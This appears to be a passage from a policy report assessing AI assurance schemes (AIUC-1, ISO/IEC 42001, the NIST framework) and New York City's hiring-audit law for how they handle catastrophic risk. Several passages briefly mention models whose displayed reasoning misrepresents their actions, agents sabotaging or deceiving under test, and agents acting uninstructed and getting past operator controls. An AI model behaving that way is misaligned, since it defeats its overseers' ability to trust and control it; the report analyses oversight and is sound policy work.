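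AIUC also proposed that the Financial Stability Board define an AI agent as a system that "pursues an externally specified goal". This reasonably describes how businesses use agents, but it excludes the case that worries alignment researchers, in which training has given the system a different goal.

The certificate includes useful protection against a misaligned agent, although it has no test designed for one. Several requirements limit which tools an agent can use and what data it can reach, and outside experts test some of those limits every quarter. An agent with access only to the refund tool cannot copy the customer database, whether an attacker has hijacked it, it has misread a request, or its training has left it with an aim nobody wanted. These limits work best while the agent is not capable enough to get around them.

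AIUC also warned the Board that the reasoning many models display as they work may not match the steps they really took. It recommended that banks rely on logs of what an agent did and treat the model's explanations as unverified. A deceptive model would find it harder to fool an auditor who followed this advice.

AIUC could add alignment to the standard with one more requirement, modelled on F002, that the vendor obtain the developer's results on sabotage, deception and behaviour during tests. This requirement would share F002's weakness, because the evidence would come from the developer. But deployers would at least start asking about alignment, which the certificate does not currently prompt them to do.

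### Who has adopted it

ElevenLabs was the first company to earn the certificate, according to Aguardic. Fieldguide followed in May 2026. KPMG has announced that it is the first Big Four firm with a certified AI capability. In November, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that BlackLine, which sells software to finance departments, had also earned the certificate.

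None of these companies is a frontier developer. The bundle has taken a requirement about weapons of mass destruction to companies that sell accounting software and voice AI, few of which would have bought such a check alone. This gives limited support to the optimistic prediction, but the requirement mostly obliges these companies to hold a document. Some of them were also already careful. Fieldguide had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its management of AI and a SOC 2 report on its controls before it added AIUC-1, so we cannot assume that the new certificate caused its good practices.

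The number of assessors has also grown. Coalfire (2026), a cybersecurity company, received provisional accreditation as an auditor in May, and Sensiba, an accounting firm, has the same status. BSI offers the audit of policies and operational controls through its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Credo AI has built the standard into its governance platform. All four businesses now have a commercial interest in more companies seeking the certificate.

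The largest step came on 19 October 2026, when AIUC announced a joint offering with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combined assurance for AI agents. SOC 2, which the AICPA governs, is the report many software companies already use to reassure business customers about security. A company renewing its SOC 2 report may now find it easy to add AIUC-1, which includes F001 and F002.

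Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners presented the offering as a review of "business risk". That label is accurate for most of the standard, since a data leak or a wrong refund costs the company money. But a biological attack would mostly harm people outside the company, so a review of business risk gives an assessor little reason to spend time on it.

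### One company in most of the roles

Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, welcomes the attempt to test agents and considers an AIUC-1 report useful evidence. Zeltser's objections concern who controls the process. The standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which one to certify. If the refund company also sold a more powerful coding agent but certified only the refund agent, a hurried buyer could see the certificate on its website and assume it covered both.

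The vendor also chooses its auditor. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and Zeltser notes that promises of fast and easy reports have already damaged confidence in SOC audits. AIUC limits this problem by controlling the technical tests, so a vendor cannot pick a more lenient tester.

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser reports Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. According to Sigman, AIUC also helps clients close gaps before it tests them. A strict tester would fail companies that colleagues had prepared, and each failure could leave AIUC with one fewer certificate to issue and perhaps one fewer insurance customer.

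Zeltser draws the comparison with credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC has used a similar comparison more favourably. According to TBPN Digest, it modelled its standard partly on the ratings of Moody's, one of those agencies.

AIUC is open about its commercial interest. It told the Financial Stability Board that certificates should never replace a bank's own judgement, and that relying on a few assurance providers could produce "correlated false confidence". The warning applies to a market in which one company runs all the technical tests for a popular certificate, because every certified agent may have the flaws those tests miss.

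The founders' main reply is that AIUC, as an insurer, loses money on claims when a certified agent fails, so it has a reason not to certify careless companies. Rating agencies, by contrast, did not have to repay investors when bonds they had rated highly collapsed.

### What insurance rewards

Goldman also reports Kvist's broader case for insurance. Kvist argues that regulation is hard to get right and that companies have begun to retreat from their voluntary safety commitments. An insurer has a financial reason to find out what goes wrong and to make its customers prevent it. American insurers helped create laboratories that tested electrical appliances, and car insurers developed crash tests. Kvist expects vendors whose agents pass the audit to get better terms, just as drivers pay less if their cars have airbags.

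This works well for the losses the ElevenLabs policy covers. Data leaks and hallucinations are common enough for an insurer to learn from its claims and adjust its prices and tests. Sensiba reports that AIUC updates the standard every quarter, partly in response to real incidents. If the tests are too lenient, the insurer should see it in its claims within a few years.

The reply is weaker when AIUC does not bear the loss. AIUC pays nothing if a certified agent fails and the vendor has no policy. Even if the vendor has one, the traditional insurers behind it may pay much of the claim, and the larger their share, the less AIUC loses by being lenient. Those insurers would then have a reason to check AIUC's work, which might be a better safeguard than AIUC's own financial exposure.

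Policy limits matter even more for catastrophic risk. An insurance policy normally has a maximum payout, and someone other than the insurer bears any loss above it. In an invented example, an agent has a 10% chance each year of a data leak that costs $1 million, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $100 billion. Its policy covers both events and pays up to $10 million.

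| Event | Average yearly cost to everyone | Average yearly cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Data leak | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Disaster | $1,000,000 | $100 |

Preventing the disaster is worth ten times as much to society as preventing the leak, but only a thousandth as much to the insurer. The insurer could sensibly offer the vendor a discount of several thousand dollars for better data protection, but no more than $100 a year for eliminating the risk of disaster, and nothing if the policy excludes disasters.

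A higher limit helps only up to a point. Neely describes AIUC's premise as the danger that a $20 coding agent could do $200 million of damage. A group of large insurers could cover that loss, but not one that exceeded their combined capital. The vendor's own liability would not deter it much either, because it would go bankrupt long before it had paid the victims. Levine (2025) points out in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* that if AI wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to sue.

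Insurers also depend on losses being independent. A fire in one house normally leaves most others standing, so premiums from many owners can pay for the damage. But many AI agents run on the same few models, so a single fault or new jailbreak could affect thousands of policyholders on the same day. For this reason, AIUC recommends that banks and regulators track how many institutions use the same model. An insurer facing this risk would probably lower its coverage limits or exclude widespread failures, which are the cases closest to a catastrophe.

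In the model of a company's effort, a premium discount like this raises the reward for easily checked work and barely changes the reward for catastrophic-risk work. This does little harm at the refund company because it was doing hardly any catastrophic-risk work anyway. The discount would be more worrying at a frontier developer whose compliance and safety teams compete for engineers.

AIUC does have one incentive that no policy limit caps. If a certified agent helped cause a disaster, customers might stop trusting the certificate, and AIUC could lose its whole business. That gives it a reason to take F001 and F002 more seriously than its expected insurance claims would justify. But the loss would still be tiny compared with the damage, and AIUC could point out that the vendor had supplied every document the standard required.

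## ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework: catastrophic risk as one entry in a management system

AIUC-1 certifies one AI agent at a time. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, applies to the organisation around the AI: who is responsible for it, how staff assess its risks and what they do when something goes wrong. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and standards, publishes a voluntary counterpart, the AI Risk Management Framework. Neither document is mainly about catastrophic risk, but a company can record such a risk in either system and handle it with the same forms, staff and meetings that it uses for privacy or bias.

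### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an outside auditor found a working process for managing AI risk, not that any particular model is safe. CEPA, a policy think tank, points out that certification does not guarantee accurate answers from ChatGPT or prevent people from misusing Claude. Nexurion's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a compliance vendor's guide, states that certification applies to the management system and not to a model or product.

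A hypothetical company that rents a language model and sells it to universities as a chemistry tutor would first write a scope statement, setting out the products and activities that its certificate will cover. *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust*, by the audit firm BDO, reports that some organisations include all their AI services from the start, while others begin with a core set. Only some include their staff's use of AI. Leaving this out matters at a frontier developer, which may use its most capable models internally before any customer sees them.

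The company then does a risk assessment, in which it lists what could go wrong, rates each risk and decides what to do about it. The tutor might give wrong answers, leak students' records or explain things badly to students who write in a second language. Someone might also use it to learn how to make a nerve agent. The standard calls for assessing the system's effects on society as well as on individuals, so the company has a reason to consider weapons. But the company writes the list itself and decides how much risk to accept.

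The company then draws up a statement of applicability, in which it declares which of the controls in the standard's annex it applies. Nexurion counts 38 controls, grouped under nine objectives. They cover areas such as policies, data, suppliers and the system life cycle, and none is specific to weapons or loss of control. According to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*, the standard does not mandate specific AI controls.

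Finally, a certification firm audits the company in two stages, first checking whether it is ready and then sampling evidence that the system works in practice. The certificate runs on a three-year cycle with surveillance audits. According to the guide *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2026), these audits always cover the company's monitoring of its own performance, its improvements and any changes, with special attention to newly added AI systems. An AI incident or a change of scope can prompt an extra audit.

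If the chemistry company listed the nerve-agent risk and promised a monthly review of suspicious conversations, the auditor can ask for the minutes. If the company never listed the risk, the auditor can question the omission but can't cite the standard for it, because the standard doesn't mention weapons, and an auditor with a background in information security may not think of the risk.

The rules for auditors are also new. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* describes a companion standard on the competence and impartiality of firms that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. CEPA reports that UKAS, the British accreditation body, accredited its first such firm, BSI, in January 2026. Some certifiers are still waiting for accreditation. Linford & Company's *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services* states that the firm is not yet accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 and that any certificates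 it issues in the meantime are unaccredited.

### Frontier developers that hold the certificate

Unlike AIUC-1, this certificate has gone to companies that train the most capable models. CEPA lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft, AWS and IBM as holders, and says AWS, Google and Microsoft obtained it for parts of their AI operations.

| Company | Stated coverage |
|---|---|
| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
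| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models |
| Anthropic | Its AI management system |

The Google entry comes from Google Cloud's own page, which names services that customers use and does not mention Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops the models. The other two come from Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement*, a vendor's summary of the companies' statements. OpenAI's description is the broadest because it includes models, but a reader can't tell from that word whether the auditor examined tests for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's certificate is in its online Trust Center, so customers can check the formal scope.

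The models that entered real companies' systems in the 2026 incidents were undergoing tests, not serving customers. A scope statement that lists only commercial services could therefore leave out the test environments where the failures began.

The companies present the certificate mainly as reassurance for business customers. When Manfra (2024), Google Cloud's head of risk and compliance, announced Google's certification, she listed concerns about bias, fairness, transparency, privacy and security. Bright Defense cites an executive at the data company Snowflake who said AWS's certification gave Snowflake confidence in its supplier. Such demand from deployers could put pressure on developers, but here evidence of good management is enough to satisfy the customer.

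The certificate also came too late to have introduced catastrophic-risk work at these companies. About two weeks before ISO and IEC published the standard, *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2023) noted that leading developers had already begun attacking their own models to find flaws and had adopted policies that tied safety measures to a model's capabilities. Certification may have made some of this work more orderly, but a list of certificate holders can't show whether it did.

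### Writing catastrophic risk into the NIST framework

NIST released its framework in January 2023. Its four functions are Govern (setting policies and responsibilities), Map (identifying risks), Measure (assessing them) and Manage (deciding what to do about them). Each function contains numbered subcategories, which companies and software vendors use as a checklist.

While NIST was drafting its framework, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to get catastrophic risk included. NIST was open to this, and an early concept paper had mentioned low-probability, high-consequence effects and the need to align ever more powerful systems. But NIST also wanted guidance that companies could act on, and it had few staff to write any. So Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) drafted some for NIST in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*.

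Their additions included a scale for rating how bad an outcome would be. It extends a NIST table for security risks with factors that could lead to catastrophe for society. A common type of risk register, which multiplies a likelihood from 1 to 5 by a severity from 1 to 5, can rank a disaster too low. The likely $1 million data leak in the AIUC-1 insurance example might score 4 × 2 = 8, and the very unlikely $100 billion disaster 1 × 5 = 5. The leak ranks first, although the disaster's expected cost is ten times higher, because a five-point scale cannot represent differences that large. The added factors give the company a reason to look at a potentially catastrophic outcome separately, whatever its score.

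Barrett and colleagues also explained why a voluntary framework might change behaviour. Insurers or courts may treat its use as evidence of due care, as already happens with NIST's cybersecurity guidance, and legislators may later make parts of it compulsory. But a company that records a weapons risk and does nothing has created written evidence against itself, so its lawyers may tell it either to act on the risk or to leave it out of the record.

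To get catastrophic risk into the NIST framework, Barrett and colleagues had to limit their immediate proposals to guidance that was clear, small, inexpensive to follow, compatible with ordinary business risk management and "measurable or at least documentable". Where nobody could measure a risk, they aimed for a process that an auditor could check. Alignment appears only near the end, as "objectives specification", among additional ideas for later versions, alongside a system's potential to improve itself.

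The first version of NIST's framework mentioned risks to society as a whole, but Barrett and colleagues found that it treated catastrophic risk more as a challenge than as a subject for detailed guidance. In November 2023 they therefore published a supplement for developers of general-purpose models, which matches each practice to one of NIST's subcategories. Under the nine practices they consider the minimum, a developer should identify whether a model could have catastrophic impacts, set limits on unacceptable risk, and check these steps before deciding to proceed with major development or deployment. The supplement addresses alignment in a practice on tracking important risks that nobody can yet measure, with badly specified objectives as one example.

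The supplement is more demanding than a general request to consider risks, because its limits can stop a release. The team tried it on GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, and rated each developer's adherence to each practice as high, medium, low or unclear. They worked only from public information, after the models had been released. The trial showed that an outsider could use the practices to assess a developer, but not that any developer had used them to make a decision. The team thought voluntary guidance was not enough and called for mandatory standards, with regulators able to enforce them.

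A later edition, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), is still aimed mainly at developers of the largest models, though its authors expect companies that build applications on those models to benefit too. Like the earlier edition, it is a university's document, separate from the supplement NIST wrote itself.

### Weapons first, loss of control absent

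NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called AI 600-1, applies the framework to generative AI. It describes twelve risks, the first of which is "CBRN Information or Capabilities", meaning help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Offensive cyber capabilities come under the ninth, information security. The others include false statements, privacy, bias, environmental effects and intellectual property.

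The twelve risks do not include loss of control or a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. NIST limited the document to risks with existing evidence and excluded "speculative risks" that more advanced future systems might pose. This rule was defensible for guidance that thousands of ordinary companies might use, but it also meant that NIST would leave out alignment until a failure occurred or experiments persuaded it that one could occur.

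In its entry on weapons, NIST wrote that recent studies had found language models gave minimal help with planning biological attacks beyond what a search engine provides. It expected specialised biological and chemical design tools to help more, and recommended monitoring. A critic of the draft objected in *NIST seeks comments on draft AI guidance documents*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, that those results applied only to models that users reach through a developer's servers. If users can download a model, they can remove its safeguards. The final text does not mention this limit, but it does restrict the finding to models available at the time of the studies.

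NIST broadened the category during drafting. In June 2024 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) commented on a draft that called it "CBRN Information". The version NIST published in July added "or Capabilities", so the title now covers the ability to design a weapon as well as facts about one.

The descriptions are followed by 212 suggested actions, each tagged with the risks it addresses. A count of the tags gives 31 actions for weapons, about 15% of the total, and nearly 60 for bias. The largest group of weapons actions, 13, belongs to Govern, which covers policies and responsibilities. Another 9 belong to Measure, 5 to Manage and 4 to Map.

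All 31 are also tagged with at least one other risk. For example, the action of setting minimum performance thresholds before approving a release is tagged with weapons, false statements and dangerous content. A company could set a threshold for false statements alone and reasonably mark the action complete. Its records would then show progress on an action tagged with weapons, although nobody there had considered weapons.

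### From the text to a company's records

The table shows how the chemistry company might apply one action from each function to the weapons risk. The codes are NIST's, and the last two columns are illustrative.

| Action | What NIST suggests | The least the company might record | What a careful company might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GV-1.3-003 | Before developing a highly capable model, plan periodic tests for weapons and cyber capabilities | "Not applicable: we rent our model" | Get the developer's results, and commission new tests if it retrains the model |
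| MP-1.1-004 | Document foreseeable illegal uses that exceed the company's risk tolerance | "User asks for help making a weapon" | Ask a chemist how someone could disguise such a request as homework |
| MS-2.6-006 | Verify that the system properly handles requests for help with weapons, cyberattacks and other abuse | A note that the tutor refused three obvious requests | Pay specialists to attack the tutor, and record how often they succeed |
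| MG-4.1-002 | Maintain processes for monitoring weapons and other risks after release | The name of the person responsible | Review suspicious conversations and measure how many the filter misses |

Each entry in the third column is a plausible response to NIST's wording. NIST does not say how many requests to test, who should write them or what failure rate is too high. It also says that not every action applies to every organisation. This is sensible, since a company that rents a model can't plan tests before the model is developed, but it also makes it easy for a company to answer "not applicable" to actions that do apply.

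Governance platforms turn this text into tasks on a screen. A platform could respond to MS-2.6-006 by sending test prompts to the tutor and storing the answers. It could instead ask a compliance officer to tick "yes" on a questionnaire and upload a policy, or let the officer set the action aside as not applicable. All three might produce the same green mark on a dashboard. The profile gives some encouragement to the first approach, because it recommends, but does not require, testing for weapons and six other risks in purpose-built environments such as NIST's Dioptra software.

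It is unclear which of these is the default at Credo AI, Holistic AI or Vanta, a company that sells compliance software, and a product page that lists support for the NIST framework doesn't settle it. A buyer could test this by registering a chemistry tutor, leaving every weapons item at its default setting and checking whether the platform still reports the system as compliant. The buyer could then upload an irrelevant document as evidence and see whether a person or the software flags it.

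There is no good figure for how many users of the framework act on the weapons entry either. CEPA notes that the framework has no official certification comparable to ISO/IEC 42001. A company can therefore adopt it, or say it has, without an outsider checking. A count of companies that "use the NIST framework" would give almost no information about catastrophic risk, so a useful survey would have to ask what each company tested and what it changed afterwards.

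### What the 2025 AI Action Plan removed

Government guidance can also change with politics. NIST wrote AI 600-1 under an executive order from President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework, according to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*.

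That list did not include weapons. The instruction affected the everyday risks in the bundle, which are the ones that supposedly crowd out catastrophic risk. It named the main framework, not AI 600-1, the generative AI profile, but if NIST applied it to both, much of the profile would need rewriting. About 70 of the profile's 212 actions are tagged for information integrity, the category that includes misinformation, and others are tagged for bias.

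The revision has been slow. In June 2026 NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still described the 2023 version as under revision and still listed AI 600-1, and it had added a concept note for a new profile on critical infrastructure. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that the agency renamed and last updated in September 2026, still listed the framework. The weapons entry therefore remains for now, mainly because NIST has not yet replaced the text around it.

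NIST has begun to deal with severe risks in separate documents. On 24 November 2026 it asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the agency's new term for AI, and "uplift" means how much a system increases what a person can do, such as make a weapon. A document about one kind of test can describe methods that would not fit in a list of 212 actions, but a company that reads only the general framework may never see it.

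### What catastrophic-risk work gains from a shared system

The best argument for this route is that a company that already has an inventory of its AI systems, a person responsible for each and a procedure for stopping one can reuse them for catastrophic risk. In the model of a company's effort, this is the case where work on one task reduces the effort needed for the other. AI 600-1 includes several such measures, among them a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk, protection for whistleblowers and criteria for switching a system off. These would be useful against a misaligned model even though NIST did not list misalignment as a risk.

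A shared vocabulary also helps. Because the Berkeley team used NIST's subcategories, a risk manager who has never read alignment research can find the place for a catastrophic risk in a familiar document. Bright Defense advises companies to map their ISO/IEC 42001 controls to the NIST framework, the EU's AI Act and SOC 2. With that mapping, an entry written once can appear in several compliance programmes, but a weak entry can be reused just as easily. If the chemistry company's only evidence is three refused requests, all four programmes may end up relying on them.

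Shared staff are a less convincing benefit. The 2026 guide to ISO/IEC 42001 describes auditors who understand both AI and management systems as scarce. They can find a missing incident plan, but judging whether a test of a model's biological weapons capabilities was hard enough takes a different specialist. CEPA expects large firms to absorb the cost of meeting both the ISO standard and an overlapping new European one, while small vendors may struggle to pay consultants and auditors. Most small vendors would have done little catastrophic-risk work anyway, so the loss there is probably slight. Nobody has published evidence on whether certification took engineers away from safety teams at frontier developers.

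The evidence is strongest for incident channels. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. They cover cases in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and gets past its operator's controls, which is close to the risk that AI 600-1 left out. The agencies started from NIST's cybersecurity framework rather than its AI framework, and they refer to individual controls in existing cybersecurity guidance. Having an established system for everyday security made it quicker to write instructions for a loss-of-control incident.

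The channels still have gaps between companies. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a May meeting where more than 400 participants discussed harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Its list of future work includes clarifying who is responsible for what among developers, deployers and users. Until those responsibilities are clear, an employee at the chemistry company who finds a student close to a working nerve-agent recipe can complete the company's certified incident procedure and still not know whom to call at the developer.

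## New York City's hiring law: what happened when bias audits became compulsory

AIUC-1, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework are voluntary, but New York City's Local Law 144 is compulsory for employers that screen job applicants with certain kinds of software. An independent auditor must test the software for bias every year, and the employer must publish the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. The audit is one of the simplest checks in the responsible AI trade, a comparison of percentages that an auditor can do in a spreadsheet. Although the law has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, its record therefore gives some idea of what to expect from harder checks.

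### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement in hiring or promotion. This can include a program that ranks CVs, but not a junk-mail filter. An employer may use such a tool only if an auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. Candidates who live in the city must also get at least ten business days' notice. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

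The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to compare results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor, although one of them still chooses and pays the auditor.

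DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no specific action whatever a bias audit shows, though other anti-discrimination laws still apply. According to Groves and colleagues (2024) in *Auditing Work*, the law relies instead on transparency, job seekers' choices and pressure on companies' reputations.

### One impact ratio, worked through

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and a tool passes 300 of the men and 200 of the women on to an interview. The selection rates are 30% and 20%. The impact ratio is a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate, so for women it is:

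20% ÷ 30% = 0.67

Local Law 144 sets no minimum for this figure, but employers usually compare it with 0.80. The tool in the example would have had to pass 240 women to reach that ratio. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing the Audits* that this is a rule of thumb and not the legal test for discrimination.

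The ratio doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees. Software that chose applicants at random would score close to 1.00. The audit also doesn't have to cover age or disability.

Small groups can produce extreme figures by chance. In one of DCWP's examples, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men. The ratio is 0.33, but it would have been 0.44 if one more Asian woman had scored above the median.

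For tools that give scores, the rules require auditors to compare how often each group scores above the median, but the employer may use a different cutoff. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the audit's impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and eight of them are men, the actual selection rates are 8% for men and 2% for women, a ratio of 0.25.

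### Employers decide whether the law applies to them

Under DCWP's rules, a tool "substantially assists" a decision if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. All three conditions depend on how the employer uses the software, which outsiders cannot see.

Suppose two companies rent the same program for ranking CVs. One gives the program's score a weight of 60% and a recruiter's rating 40%, so it needs an audit. The other weights them equally and can argue that it needs no audit, because the score does not outweigh the rating. An applicant might face almost the same treatment at both. Companies have more discretion over scope here than under AIUC-1, where the vendor chooses which agent to certify, because they can conclude that they need no audit at all.

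Groves and colleagues studied 46 public comments on a draft of the rules and found that software vendors had lobbied for narrower definitions. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" condition because they expected employers to use it to avoid complying, but the city kept it.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They searched as a job seeker might, in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the students' findings and asking employers for corrections, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. Most of the sample came from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may not hold for employers such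 as warehouses or restaurants.

The study can't show whether the 95% of employers without a visible audit broke the law. An employer might use no such tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have judged its tool exempt. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that it prefers to keep private. It might also have sent its notices by email, or posted everything on a page the students missed. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York, which is lawful and perhaps useful, but leaves applicants elsewhere with the same software.

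Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fail that rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues calculated that a year of violations would cost a company at most $547,500, while a published ratio of 0.67 could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant bring a much more expensive case. A company's lawyers might therefore reasonably advise it to withhold the audit and risk the fine.

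### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports by 11 auditors, containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

This figure and the earlier study's count different things, so they do not necessarily conflict. A full audit reports up to 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and fourteen for combinations. If each had the 2.3% chance of being low that Wright and colleagues observed, and the chances were independent, about 40% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. This is only a rough estimate, because the ratios within an audit are not independent. All the low ratios appeared in the breakdowns by race or by race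 and sex together, where groups are smaller, and none came from comparing men with women overall.

Missing data was a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the ratios. For example, a tool that passes 300 of 1,000 men and 270 of 1,000 women has a ratio of 0.90. If another 200 applicants did not state their sex, and all of them were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 270 ÷ 1,200, or 22.5%, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. If the tool passed all 200 women, the ratio would be 1.31. On these extreme assumptions, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the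 known ones.

Some audits hardly examined the tool. The rules allow "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and DCWP sets no requirements for that data. About 16% of the reports used test data, and in some of these the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit measured that function instead of the tool. Other reports pooled applicants from several employers, as the rules permit, so a reader often could not tell how many came from the company that posted the report.

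Yearly reporting was also patchy. Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, and some companies had replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor gave a failing result.

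### What auditors said about the work

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists between July and December 2023. The law puts the duty to get an audit on employers, but the vendor usually holds the data, and auditors described vendors who cited trade secrets or non-disclosure agreements when asked for it. One said auditors had to be aggressive to get what they needed. The bank in the mortgage chatbot example would have the same trouble if its certificate required evidence about the underlying model, and it would probably have less leverage than it would with a legal duty behind the request.

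Clients could be difficult too. One auditor compared their reactions to the stages of grief, starting with the hope that they had sent the wrong data. Some clients collected no information on ethnicity and concluded that their tools could not be biased. One had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male.

The auditors also had room to please their clients. One said it would be easy to select rows of data that produced "stellar results", but denied doing so. Some sold help preparing for an audit or fixing the problems it found, and they disagreed about whether an independent auditor should give advice at all. Two interviewees said broader responsible AI services paid better than the audit itself.

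Selling those extra services may have done some good. Several interviewees said the law had given clients a reason to improve how they managed AI more generally, and one reported that the audit gave staff a single document about a system and the confidence to question how the company used it. Defenders of bundles hope for this result, where a required check leads clients to do more than the law requires. But the evidence comes from people who sell that additional work, and none of it concerned catastrophic risk.

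### How the city enforced it

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of DCWP's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the system "ineffective". DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, including ones with the quality of the audit, the auditor's independence and where the company had posted the results.

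All 32 companies had published something, so they were probably among the more conscientious. DCWP would learn about employers that had published nothing mainly through complaints, which it rarely received. When state auditors called the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

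Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits and gains if employers expect stricter enforcement, report that DCWP blamed limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. It refused to look for violations that nobody had complained about, to study why complaints were so few, or to investigate all 17 potential problems. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the agency no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller found that the law allows this. The law's text supports the Comptroller, at least on going to court, because it lets the city's lawyers bring a case without waiting for a complaint.

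The agency has changed since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, whose early priorities include algorithmic decisions, and an agency with a larger budget, more staff and a research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine stressed enforcing the city's existing laws in a speech reported in October 2026 by The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. More staff should help, but the best test would be for state auditors to repeat their review and see whether DCWP now finds the problems they find.

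### What this implies for harder checks

Local Law 144 covers a single subject, so it can't show whether bias work displaces catastrophic-risk work inside a company. The City Council evidently remained interested in AI after passing the law, although holding a hearing takes much less work than legislating. At a Council hearing on AI in October 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, testified that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path.

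We can learn more from the law about checkbox compliance. Bias audits have a formula, a customary threshold and a legal penalty, yet some auditors tested random numbers and the regulator missed most of what state auditors found. Tests for dangerous capabilities have no agreed formula, so a weak test would be harder to spot. Gerchick and colleagues could criticise the bias audits largely because anyone can recalculate a percentage. Developers would also have the same incentive as employers to hide bad results.

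Scope may be less of a problem for frontier developers. New York has thousands of employers whose use of hiring software nobody can observe, but frontier developers are few and well known, so a regulator could read every report they publish. Deployers are more like New York's employers, because they are numerous and can easily decide that a requirement about weapons does not concern them.

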